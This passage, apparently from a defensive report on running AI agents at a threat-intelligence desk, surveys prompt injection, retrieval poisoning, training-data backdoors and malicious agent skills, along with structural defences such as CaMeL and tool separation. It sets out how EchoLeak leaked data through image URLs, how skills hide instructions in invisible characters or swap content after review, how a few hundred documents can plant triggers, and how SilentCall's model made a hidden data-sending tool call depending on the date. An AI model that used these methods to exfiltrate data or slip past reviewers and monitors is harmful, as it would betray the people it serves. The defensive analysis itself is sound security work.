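An attacker with access to a shared feed can also tamper with a genuine report from a respected source. A score based on the source would be little help, because the source is real. ARBITRA instead uses evidence inside the report. Three specially trained models each list the hacking techniques the report describes. The software accepts any technique that all three list. For each of the others, the models generate arguments for and against, which the software weighs.

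Jin and Shin tested ARBITRA on 31 public reports, first unaltered and then altered in three ways. Precision is the share of listed techniques that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct techniques that the system found.

| Version of the reports | ARBITRA precision | GPT-5.5 precision | ARBITRA recall | GPT-5.5 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 72.2% | 33.5% | 63.5% | 56.1% |
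| False claims about techniques added | 66.2% | 26.6% | 57.6% | 51.2% |
| Sentences from unrelated reports added | 65.7% | 27.8% | 55.1% | 50.4% |
| True techniques reworded | 69.6% | 32.0% | 54.5% | 51.1% |

Across the three kinds of tampering, ARBITRA lost an average of 7.0% of its original precision and GPT-5.5 lost 14.0%. Rewording remains a weakness for ARBITRA, which lost 14% of its recall compared with 9% for GPT-5.5, because its models can't debate a technique that none of them detected.

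The gap between the two systems on unaltered reports probably overstates ARBITRA's general advantage, since its models had been trained on other reports from the same dataset. On a second dataset, GPT-5.5 did better overall, although ARBITRA was more precise. ARBITRA took 146 seconds per report, compared with 41 seconds for GPT-5.5, but that difference hardly matters to a desk that issues one briefing a day.

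A wholly invented report is harder to catch. ARBITRA checks whether the text supports each technique, and a careful forger will supply text that does. ARBITRA is therefore useful against a clumsy insertion or a feed that mixes up two incidents, but it can't establish that either incident took place.

### Scoring, isolation and corroboration

Another defence is to keep one document from affecting how the model reads another. RobustRAG, a method that Jia and colleagues describe, has the model answer separately from each retrieved document and then combines the answers. If one of five documents is false, it supplies only one of the five answers, however persuasive it is. An instruction in that document to trust no other source has no effect on the other four answers. But isolating the documents makes it harder to connect facts from different reports, and the defence fails if all five documents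 are planted, as they nearly always were in the PoisonedRAG tests.

Retrieving more documents can dilute the false ones, but only if true ones exist. For a new threat they may not.

Corroboration requires somebody else to have observed the same thing. Jia and colleagues suggest requiring agreement between several authors but did not test it, and those authors may all be repeating one person. For example, a false report might appear on a small company's blog in the morning, a news site might cover it by noon, and two other blogs might rewrite the news story by evening. A feed might then import the server address from one of them. The research agent would have five documents that all originate from the first blog post, and isolation would count them as five votes. AuthRank could do worse, because it may treat the later articles as citations of the first post and raise that post's score.

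| Situation | Source scoring | Isolating each document | Counting independent origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false page from an unknown author among several true ones | Ranks it lower | Limits it to one vote | Finds one origin |
| False pages fill every place in the search results | May lead to "unknown" | Fails | Works if the desk can trace the pages |
| Respected outlets repeat one false report | May raise its score | Fails | Finds one origin |
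| A true first report from an unknown author | May suppress it | Depends on how the software counts silent documents | Keeps it as unconfirmed |

Counting origins is the only one of these defences that deals with repetition, and it takes the most work. For each claim, the desk has to record its provenance, including who observed the event and how. A captured file or an entry in a victim's logs counts as an observation, but "according to researchers" does not. Two articles that share an unusual mistake, a screenshot or an identical list of addresses probably have the same origin. Open feeds need the same treatment, since six feeds may list a domain because one person submitted it once.

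Software can also miss genuine agreement between reports. Jin and Shin note that security companies gave at least four names to the group behind the SolarWinds intrusion before they settled on who was responsible. A program that matched reports by name would have treated these as several unrelated stories.

A state agency has an advantage here because it can check a public report against independent sources, such as satellite images or intercepts. None of these experiments tested that kind of check. Some intercepts are not independent, however. If two officials are recorded discussing the morning's news, the recording would not independently confirm it, but a model's summary might present it as confirmation.

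At the desk, the research agent reads each of the five articles separately and records every claim, its evidence and the source it credits. Ordinary software groups the articles by origin and finds only one, the small company's blog. An analyst then searches the partners' logs for the server address. If a partner's machine contacted that address and malware run in the sandbox does the same, the claim has support independent of the blog.

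If the search finds nothing, the desk's response depends on what the claim would change. The desk can add an address to a watch list on the basis of a single unconfirmed report, so that an unknown researcher's discovery isn't lost. It can't use such a report to clear an address or suppress an alert, a rule that would have defeated the blog post in the AuthRank example whatever its score. It also can't use one to add an address to the indicator feed, from which an error could spread. If the threat is urgent, the desk can still include the report in the briefing, but only as one company's unconfirmed claim, however many articles repeat it.

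## Limiting what a misled model can read, change and send

Some planted text will get past the checks on samples, logs and web pages, so the desk also needs to know what a misled model could read, which records it could change and where it could send text. Ordinary software can enforce limits on all three, and the wording of a document has no effect on those limits.

### Why the NCSC doubts there will be a complete fix

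Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued for such limits in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, wrote it for security staff who assume that prompt injection is much like SQL injection, the older attack on databases through web forms.

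Engineers fixed SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Developers use filters, training and labels to try to make it distinguish instructions from data. The model has no such distinction built in, so David C thinks there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection.

David C prefers to compare prompt injection to an older problem called the confused deputy, in which someone with few privileges tricks a program with more privileges into acting for them. At the example desk, the author of a web page can't search the partner emails, but the research agent can, and a planted sentence might get the agent to search on the author's behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume the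 worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model has. He suggests that the task may not suit a language model if the organisation can't accept the remaining risk.

He also passes on a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Anybody might have written a web page, so an agent reading one should have a stranger's access, which doesn't include the desk's archive. If the agent has already read a partner's email, taking away its access to partner material doesn't remove the email from its context window, so the desk has to read the email and the web page in separate sessions.

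### Labels and filters

Marking untrusted text as data, as the desk already does with malware samples, is the weakest defence. It takes almost no effort, and David C recommends it as a way to make attacks harder, but in the log experiments it worked against only some kinds of planted text.

A screening filter reads each document before the model does and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Some filters search for phrases, while others, called classifiers, are small models trained on examples. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the phrase-matching part of an open-source filter on 8,276 attacks from three public collections. It caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to ignore its instructions and about 99% of those that tried to extract data, but only 35% to 45% of subtler instructions without such keywords. An attacker targeting a particular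 desk would probably use the subtler kind.

False alarms are a particular problem for a CTI desk because it collects articles about attacks. Munirathinam ran the filter on 339 harmless texts containing words typical of attacks. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of them, or 3.8% after he added a detector for reworded attacks. At those rates, the desk would hold back between one and seven of its 170 reports and articles each day. If planted instructions are as rare in its collection as on the open web, an analyst would see more than a thousand false alarms for each real one. The true ratio is probably better, since many articles don't mention prompt injection, but still bad enough that people would stop reading the alarms carefully.

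A filter's published score may also be a poor guide to how it handles new material. One of Munirathinam's detectors looks for sudden changes in writing style. It scored perfectly on his own test set, then caught none of 30 reworded instructions in a fresh set of business documents. Adding two other detectors raised the number caught to 22.

Defences work much less well when the attacker adapts to them. Munirathinam cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks beat each of eight published defences against indirect injection more than half the time. In his own small test, the detector for reworded attacks caught 19 of 20 before the attacker adapted and none afterwards. A filter is still useful as an alarm because it is an easy way to catch careless attackers, but it isn't a reason to give the model behind it more permissions. David C advises buyers to be wary of any product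 that claims to stop prompt injection.

### Training models to resist

The clearest recent progress has come from training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learns to attack other models through self-play, in which an attacker and a defender improve by competing against each other. OpenAI then trains new models to resist these attacks. Developers publish the results in system cards, which are reports on how they tested a model before release.

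Many of these results come from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in the US and UK, report on one of these competitions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from OpenAI's own tests and from 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its 2026 competitions. The figures below for the Claude models come from two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and one in VentureBeat, *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. The figure for GPT-6 Sol, a model related to Astra, comes from Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

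| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Gray Swan | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Gray Swan | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% |
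| Claude Opus 4.8, extra safeguards off | Anthropic, web browsing | 1 | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra safeguards on | Anthropic, web browsing | 1 | 0.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, indirect injection | 1 | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect injection | 1 | 2.87% |

The rates have fallen quickly, but they are hard to compare across companies. Gray Swan may have used different attacks for different system cards, so the gap between 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for Astra is only weak evidence that Opus 5 is safer. The Opus 4.8 rows also show how much of the protection can come from software around the model, which a desk may not get if it runs the model through its own software.

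The Opus 4.5 results help show how much an attacker gains by trying again, which the log experiments left open. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Some targets resist repeated attempts, but 100 attempts still produced at least one success in most cases.

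Opus 5 did better still in the browser test, where no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. The Decoder suggests that this may have solved the problem for browsers. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and attackers don't choose their targets at random. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the next model as more resistant than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test, but also warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

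If both figures come from the same test, these attacks succeed almost 14 times as often against GPT-6 Sol as against GPT-6 Astra. A desk that received one such attack a day would see about ten successful attacks a year with Sol and fewer than one with Astra. These figures also go out of date quickly. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, less than eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra, and a desk that upgrades a model can't assume that the old rate still applies.

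For intelligence work, the main weakness of the Gray Swan test is that it counts an attack as successful only if the agent does something harmful, such as stealing or destroying data, compromising a system or moving money. It would not count an attack that removed one server address from a summary or changed "possibly" to "very likely" in a report. A model could therefore score 0% on such a test and still be easy to mislead about the facts.

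Models also leak data without anyone attacking them. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. The model sent data where it shouldn't have in 4.3% of the relevant tasks. Telling it when to ask the user for approval didn't help (the rate was 4.5%), but the same policy cut the older GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 14.1% to 8.8%. OpenAI designed these tasks to be difficult, so everyday rates should be lower, but the desk still has a reason to limit what its models can send, even without an adversary.

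### Keeping the model that reads away from the tools

Structural separation is the strongest defence because it still works when a model gives in. The basic design has two models. One reads hostile text but has no tools, and the other has tools but never reads hostile text. Suppose an analyst asks what a new article contains about a ransomware gang:

1. The request goes to the planning model, which can ask for searches and documents.
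2. The planning model asks for the article. Ordinary software gives the article to the reading model, in a fresh session with nothing else in it.
3. The reading model fills in a form with fixed fields, such as the date of the event and its type, chosen from a short list.
4. The software checks each field and rejects anything in the wrong format.
5. The planning model receives the checked fields and decides what to do next.

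If the article contains an order to email the archive to a stranger, the reading model may well obey it. But the model has no email tool and has not been given the archive, and the form has no field for passing the order to the planning model.

The design fails if the form has a free-text field, because a planted instruction can reach the planning model through a field such as "summary". Even a strictly checked field may have room for one. A domain name can be up to 253 characters long, which is enough for a short sentence with hyphens between the words. The software should therefore replace the real domain with a label such as "domain 3" before passing the form to the planning model. If the planning model requests a search of the logs for domain 3, the software fills in the name.

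Passing information to the planning model only through a form makes the system less flexible. An analyst who reads about an unexpected second victim will look into it, but the planning model won't receive that information unless the form has a place for it. The desk can't remove all of the risk without giving up some of an agent's freedom to follow up what it reads.

### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

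Separation prevents text in a document from changing the system's plan, but the plan may still rely on details from that document. Suppose an analyst tells the system to send a technical note to the contact named in a partner's latest email. If an attacker has edited the email to name a different contact, the system will follow the analyst's plan but send the note to the wrong person.

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a 2025 system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, is meant to close this gap. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later proposal for checking CaMeL's plans before they run, describes how the original works. The planning model receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When the program needs something from a document, the interpreter has the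 reading model extract it and stores the result with two tags, one recording where the value came from and the other recording who may read it.

Before each use of a tool, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code written in advance by people. The policy checks the tool, the values it would receive and their tags, then allows or denies the action. In the example, the recipient's address is tagged as coming from an email. If the desk's policy only allows recipients from the desk's own contact list, the interpreter refuses to send the note, without having to detect that the email is suspicious.

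CaMeL works without retraining or inspecting the model, so a desk can use it with a commercial one. Microsoft Research's FIDES, which Munirathinam describes, takes a related approach, labelling material by how secret and how trustworthy it is. The protection such systems give depends on their policies, and somebody has to write one for every tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a study of what businesses would need to use it, recommends a stricter language than Python, because features such as Python's error handling make it hard to prove in advance that information can't leak.

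Like any two-model design, CaMeL has trouble with open-ended research because it makes the plan before anyone has read the material. "Find every report on this domain and list the dates" is easy to plan, but "Read these reports and follow up anything odd" is harder because the next step depends on hostile text. For tasks like the second, the desk can have the system stop after each round and let an analyst choose what to follow up. This takes time, but analysts already work with junior colleagues in roughly this way.

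### How EchoLeak got data out

EchoLeak was a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. Cross notes that an attacker could use it to extract data without any action by the user. The attacker sent the employee an email with planted instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, its search could retrieve that email along with private documents. The model then put private information into a web address in its answer, and the employee's software automatically contacted the address to load an image. GeminiJack, the flaw in Google's enterprise search, worked in much the same way.

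The leak happened because the model had access to private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, all at once. Removing any one of these would have prevented it. The desk's research agent has all three. It can search an archive that includes partner emails, it reads web pages that anyone can write, and it can follow links and draft replies. The agent's job requires reading untrusted text, so the desk has to keep that text separate from the private data or block the ways the agent can send data out.

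The ways data can leave a system are easy to overlook. A model that can't send email may still be able to leak data through a query to an outside search engine, or through an address in a draft that someone's mail program will open. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, a misled model can send secrets in a message that looks ordinary. Even the agent's choice of link can leak information. If a hostile page has 26 links, the one the agent opens could reveal to the page's owner one letter of something the agent has read. So neither the machine that fetches pages for the desk nor the model that picks the links should have access to the archive.

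### Closed networks and compartments

A classified network usually has no connection to the internet, so an attack like EchoLeak would fail at the last step. The model might put a secret into a web address, but the secret would not reach the attacker. The published tests all used commercial products or simulations, so conclusions about state agencies are inferred from how the software works.

Isolating a model does not fully prevent leaks, because the reports it helps write are meant to be shared. An agency may write a secret assessment and then a less secret version for an ally or the police. If a model drafts the second version with the full assessment in its context window, text planted in the source material could lead it to include a detail that should have been left out. The attacker would need to see the less secret version, or know someone who does, which makes this attack harder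 than EchoLeak but not impossible.

Agencies also divide their secrets into compartments, so that even an officer with a high clearance can read only what the job requires. A search tool that runs under a single account with broad access might retrieve a passage from a compartment the user has no right to see, and the model would blend it into an answer with no sign of where it came from. The search should therefore run with the permissions of the person asking. Even then, the user could forward the answer to someone who isn't cleared to see everything in it.

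CaMeL tags a value with who may read it, and a similar tag could control forwarding. Suppose one partner allows an email to go to 25 of the desk's 40 recipients, another partner allows 30 for a second email, and 18 recipients are on both lists. A sentence that draws on both emails can go only to those 18. Software can work this out from a record of what was in the context window, without interpreting the sentence. The record doesn't show which material influenced the sentence, so the software has to apply the limits on all of it. If the drafting model reads all the day's material in one session, the whole briefing can go only to recipients cleared for every source. Drafting each of the 12 items in a separate session avoids this, but the model may then miss a connection between two items.

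These limits do not protect accuracy. An adversary who knows that an agency is listening to a phone line can read out a false order on it, or a sentence meant for the model that will summarise the call. An attacker who wants the agency to believe something false or miss something true only has to get material into the pipeline, and does not need the model to send anything out. Isolation may make such errors harder to notice if it prevents the model from checking a claim against public sources.

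### Permissions and forms for the desk

The desk can apply all this by splitting up its research agent and taking the sending tools away from every model:

| Part of the pipeline | What it can read | What it can change | What it can send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading model | One article, email, log excerpt or sample | One form | Nothing |
| Planning model | The analyst's request and checked fields | A list of searches to run | Nothing |
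| Fetching software | Public web pages | The store of original pages | Page requests, from a machine that can't reach the archive |
| Drafting model | The forms and chosen passages for one item | One draft item | Nothing |
| Feed software | Indicators that an analyst has approved | The indicator feed | The feed, to its subscribers |
| Mailing software | The approved briefing | Nothing | The briefing, to a fixed list of 40 |

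The triage model becomes a reading model for logs and samples, using the forms and evidence rules described earlier. It can no longer discard items. It fills in a verdict, and ordinary software discards the item only if the other conditions are met.

The drafting model is the exception to strict separation because it can't write a good briefing from dates and drop-down choices alone. It has to read some passages from the articles, and one of those might contain a planted instruction. The desk can accept this risk because the model has no tools and receives only the material for one item. The worst it can do is write a bad draft, which a person will read before release. The software also removes images from the draft and rebuilds every link from the stored originals because, in EchoLeak, data left through a web address in finished text.

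For a web article, the reading model fills in this form:

| Field | What it may contain | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | One of eight types, or "other" | Sends "other" to an analyst |
| Group | A number from the desk's list, or "not listed" | The number exists |
| Date of event | A date, or "not given" | The date is not in the future |
| Domains, addresses and file fingerprints | Exact copies from the article | Each one appears in the original |
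| Evidence offered | Captured file, log entry, another report or none | The answer is one of the four |
| Certainty | Stated as fact, likely or possible | The answer is one of the three |
| Supporting passage | Its start and end positions in the article | The positions exist |

The form has no field for the article's urgency or trustworthiness. The article's author would like to influence both, so the desk judges them from other information, such as whether any partner runs the affected software. The form does have a field for certainty, because a model can easily change "possible" to "likely" when it rewrites a sentence.

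This arrangement is slower to use than an unrestricted agent, and some articles won't fit any event type. If one in ten is labelled "other", an analyst has 17 more articles to read each day. The desk can reduce that number by adding event types, but each new type needs its own rules for what happens next.

The limits also give the desk early warning of an attack. David C recommends logging the model's inputs and outputs, including its use of tools, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right, and failed attempts leave traces. The desk's reading model doesn't need tools, so if it requests one, the software refuses the request, keeps the article and alerts an analyst. This alert should produce far fewer false alarms than a filter that searches for suspicious phrases, because it depends on what the model did with the text.

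### When a valid field holds a falsehood

Suppose an article's author invents an intrusion, blames it on a listed ransomware gang, and supplies a date, a server address that belongs to a competitor, and a citation to an entry in the victim's logs. The reading model copies all of this accurately, every field passes, and the desk now has a well-formatted but false report in its records.

Separation stopped the article from making the pipeline send, delete or reveal anything, but it wasn't designed to judge whether the intrusion took place. The form could make a false claim more convincing, because a row of checked fields looks more reliable than a paragraph on an unknown blog. "Checked" on an analyst's screen should mean only that the format is right, and the screen should show the source's name beside it.

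A planted instruction can also make the reading model fill in the form wrongly, and software can catch some of these errors. It can compare each address on the form with the article to find any that the model made up. It can also search the article for everything formatted like an address. If it finds nine and the form lists eight, someone should find out why the ninth is missing. A wrong choice from a list is harder to catch. If the planted text causes the model to select "possible" for a claim that the article states as fact, the answer is still valid, so checking the format won't reveal the error. A second reading model from another developer might choose differently, and the article would then go to an analyst.

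The desk can also limit the actions that a false field triggers. The planning model may use a date or a group number from a stranger's article to start a search, because a wasted search does little harm. The desk's rules on unconfirmed reports apply to anything more serious. In the case of the invented intrusion, the planning model starts a search of the partners' logs, which finds no trace of the server. The address stays on the watch list, and an analyst who wants to know why can go straight to the passage in the article.

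## Models, prompts and connectors supplied by others

Denying the reading model access to the tools protects the desk from hostile documents only if the desk's own models, instructions and software are sound, and other people supplied most of these. The code that criminals added to LiteLLM in March 2026 could have reached the desk in a routine update, bypassing every check on the 400 daily items.

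The desk therefore needs a second map, of components instead of inputs:

| Component | Who can alter it | What the desk can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The supplier, and anyone whose text enters the training data | Its answers |
| Downloaded model weights | The developer, and anyone who republishes a copy | Its answers, the file's signature and the weights |
| Fine-tuning data | Desk staff, partners, and authors of text in the archive | Every example |
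| Standing instructions and report templates | Anyone with editing rights, including some software suppliers | Every word |
| Connectors to feeds and databases | Their programmers, and the programmers of any package they use | The code, the permissions and the traffic |
| Agent skills | The skill's author, and whoever controls the pages it links to | The files, but not later changes to the linked pages |

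A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A desk that downloads them can run the model on its own computers. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, often an organisation's own documents. Connectors are programs that let a model search a database or take in a feed. Skills are text files of instructions, sometimes with code, that give an agent a new ability.

### How training can hide a trigger

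A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase or name. An attacker can plant one by adding training examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour, which the model learns like any other pattern. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so they don't reveal the backdoor.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports that an attacker can poison a large model with about as few documents as a small one. Earlier research assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make a large model very hard to poison. The team, which included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned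 document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their data.

Almost anyone could publish 250 web pages. But the backdoor Souly and colleagues planted made the model produce gibberish, which is easy to notice and of little use for misleading an intelligence desk. They also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German.

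Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. They poisoned 0.1% of the text in pretraining, the first and largest stage, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands. Their largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of requests that mentioned a file path containing a certain company's name. On standard benchmarks, the poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5%, against 58.3% for a clean one. The most effective poison stated the rule linking the path to the command in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software fix, which leaves a filter little to detect.

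However, 0.1% of the text came to about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the attack worked on 1.4% of requests. The figure of 250 therefore should not be quoted for a backdoor that makes a finished agent do something an attacker would want.

The evidence on whether clean training removes a backdoor is mixed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough to plant a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time. Later training on clean examples of preferred answers deactivated it. The same kind of training made almost no difference for Hu and colleagues, perhaps because their backdoor dated from pretraining. A desk that buys a model can't know whether clean training would deactivate any backdoor it contains.

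Software can find some backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner for models with published weights. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. A sample that small is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the scanner can't check a hosted model without access to the weights, and that a buyer's main option with a flagged model is to discard it.

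Another method may give an analyst a lead on a backdoor's trigger without finding the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied it to a model that turns abusive when a prompt begins with a marker for deployment. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them activated the backdoor.

### Clean data that activates poisoned data

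A desk that tests a doubtful batch of training data by fine-tuning a model on that batch alone can wrongly conclude that the data is safe. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The researchers told the model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else.

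Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned lists alone leave it unclear whether German goes with the name or with the task of continuing a list. Training favours the task, because it is the more prominent feature, so nothing shows up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists involve the same task without German, which leaves only the name to explain it. A simple formula expresses the idea:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

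L is the strength of the behaviour when the trigger appears, from 0 to 1. The number of poisoned examples is p, the number of clean ones is n, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c are how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the name, respectively. If a is 50 and c is 1,500, then 5,000 poisoned examples give an L of about 0.03 on their own and 0.76 when combined with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. These values are near the measured 0% and 72%, but Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, so the match is weak evidence for the formula. The formula also can't explain why a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the behaviour from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

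The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. The poisoned examples in that experiment showed a model gaming a test after being told to pass it by any means. When given that instruction, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 6.7% of the time. The rate rose to 15.7% when clean answers to similar tasks made up most of the data. Adding school mathematics problems instead did not produce this increase.

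### A model fine-tuned on past reports

If the desk fine-tunes its drafting model on the archive to match the house style, it should train only on released briefing items. The archive gains about 62,000 collected reports and articles a year (170 a day) and about 4,400 briefing items (12 a day). If the collected pages were in the training data, an outsider could control 0.4% of a year's intake by planting 250 pages. With only released items, the outsider would have to get false text past an analyst hundreds of times.

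The remaining risk comes from insiders and compromised accounts. An insider might change "likely" to "possible" in 500 old items about one hacking group. If the archive follows one template, thousands of other items have the same format and task but concern other groups, which makes the archive resemble the clean data that worked best for Clarke and colleagues. A test on the 500 items alone might show nothing, but a model trained on the full archive could learn to associate the weaker wording with that group's name. It would then understate the evidence against that group and draft normally about all the others.

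This example extrapolates from experiments that used lists of numbers, bird names and similar material, never intelligence reports. But the precautions take little effort. The desk should test the model it will use, trained on the full mixture, by giving it the same evidence under different groups' names and comparing the certainty of the drafts. It should also compare the training items with the versions it originally sent out, which would expose the insider's edits directly.

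In the German experiment, removing the names from all the examples eliminated the effect. The desk could remove partners' names and template markings before training, a measure Clarke and colleagues propose but did not test. It can't, however, remove the hacking groups' names without making the examples useless. The simplest alternative is to skip fine-tuning and put the style rules and a few approved examples in the drafting model's instructions, where a person can read every word.

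The experiments leave several questions about the models that agencies buy unanswered. The largest model in the three main studies had 13 billion weights, and leading commercial models are far larger. Hu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often on larger models. They expect models beyond the sizes they tested to be at least as vulnerable, but could not afford to test them. The planted behaviours were also easy to define, such as a change of language or a fixed command. Planting a slanted judgement about a foreign government may take more examples, or may not be possible with this method. The researchers planted all of these backdoors themselves, so the results can't show how many commercial models contain one.

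### Skills that hide or change their instructions

Malicious agent skills are already common. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that skills run with the user's privileges and that public registries barely vet them. In February 2026, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* reported hundreds of actively malicious skills for OpenClaw, a popular personal agent. ESET later analysed about 900,000 skills and judged more than 3,000 malicious, or about one in 300, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns*.

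By October, VirusTotal had analysed 35,878 skills. Its *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) highlights skills containing instructions that a reviewer would not see. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* demonstrates one way to hide them, using characters that don't appear on screen but that some models read as text. White text in a PDF similarly hides instructions from a person but not from a model. The desk can use ordinary software to reject any skill or prompt file that contains invisible characters.

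A skill can also change after it passes review. In June 2026 the security company AIR published a harmless-looking skill that told agents to fetch further instructions from a web address. According to *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026), the skill passed every check, and AIR then replaced the content at the address. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the scanners included ones from Cisco and NVIDIA, and that the skill reached 26,000 agents. That number comes from AIR, which sells security products. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes criminals who used a similar delay, cloning existing skills and only later adding code to steal passwords and other credentials.

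Deleting a bad skill may not undo its effects. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* warns that instructions the skill wrote into an agent's memory file can remain indefinitely. At a reporting desk, such an instruction might tell the agent to treat one vendor as authoritative, which would affect every later search.

None of the desk's models needs a skill from a public registry. The greater risk is that an analyst installs one on a personal AI assistant at work. The skill would then have the analyst's access to the archive, without any of the pipeline's limits.

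### Keeping components under control

The desk's own instructions and templates need as much care as anything it downloads. If someone edited the article form so that an empty certainty field defaulted to "possible", each briefing would look normal, and the error would show up only when someone compared many items. In *AI Skills as an Emerging Attack Surface in Critical Sectors*, Kropotov, Yarochkin and Gelfand add that skills can reveal an organisation's procedures and decision criteria. The same applies to the desk's prompts, since an attacker who reads the triage instructions learns what the desk discards.

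The desk follows this procedure for every component:

1. It keeps an inventory of each model, prompt, template, training set, connector and skill, with its version, its supplier, its permissions and a named owner. Anything that runs without an entry counts as an incident.
2. It pins versions, so that nothing updates until someone approves the change. For a hosted model, this means requesting a fixed version by name, if the supplier offers one. A skill that loads a web page can't be pinned, so the desk copies the page into its own files or rejects the skill.
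3. It checks the publisher's digital signature on each file before installing it and records the file's fingerprint to detect later changes. A valid signature shows that the file is the one the publisher signed, but a publisher can sign a poisoned model without knowing it.
4. A second person approves each change to a prompt or template, after seeing the old and new wording side by side and the drafts that each produces from the same stored inputs.
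5. Each connector gets its own account with the least access that works. A connector to a threat feed needs to read that feed, and has no reason to write to it or to search partner emails.
6. After every model update the desk repeats its full set of tests, including those for planted text, and keeps the old version ready in case the new one does worse.

*SilentCall* (2026) shows why limited permissions matter even when tests go well. It describes an open model fine-tuned to make one extra tool call, which sent data out, if the system date was in 2026. The user received the same answer with or without the call. Tests run under a 2025 date would have missed it. A drafting model with no tools could not make that call, whatever its training. Running some tests under future dates would also help, although the desk can't try every possible trigger.

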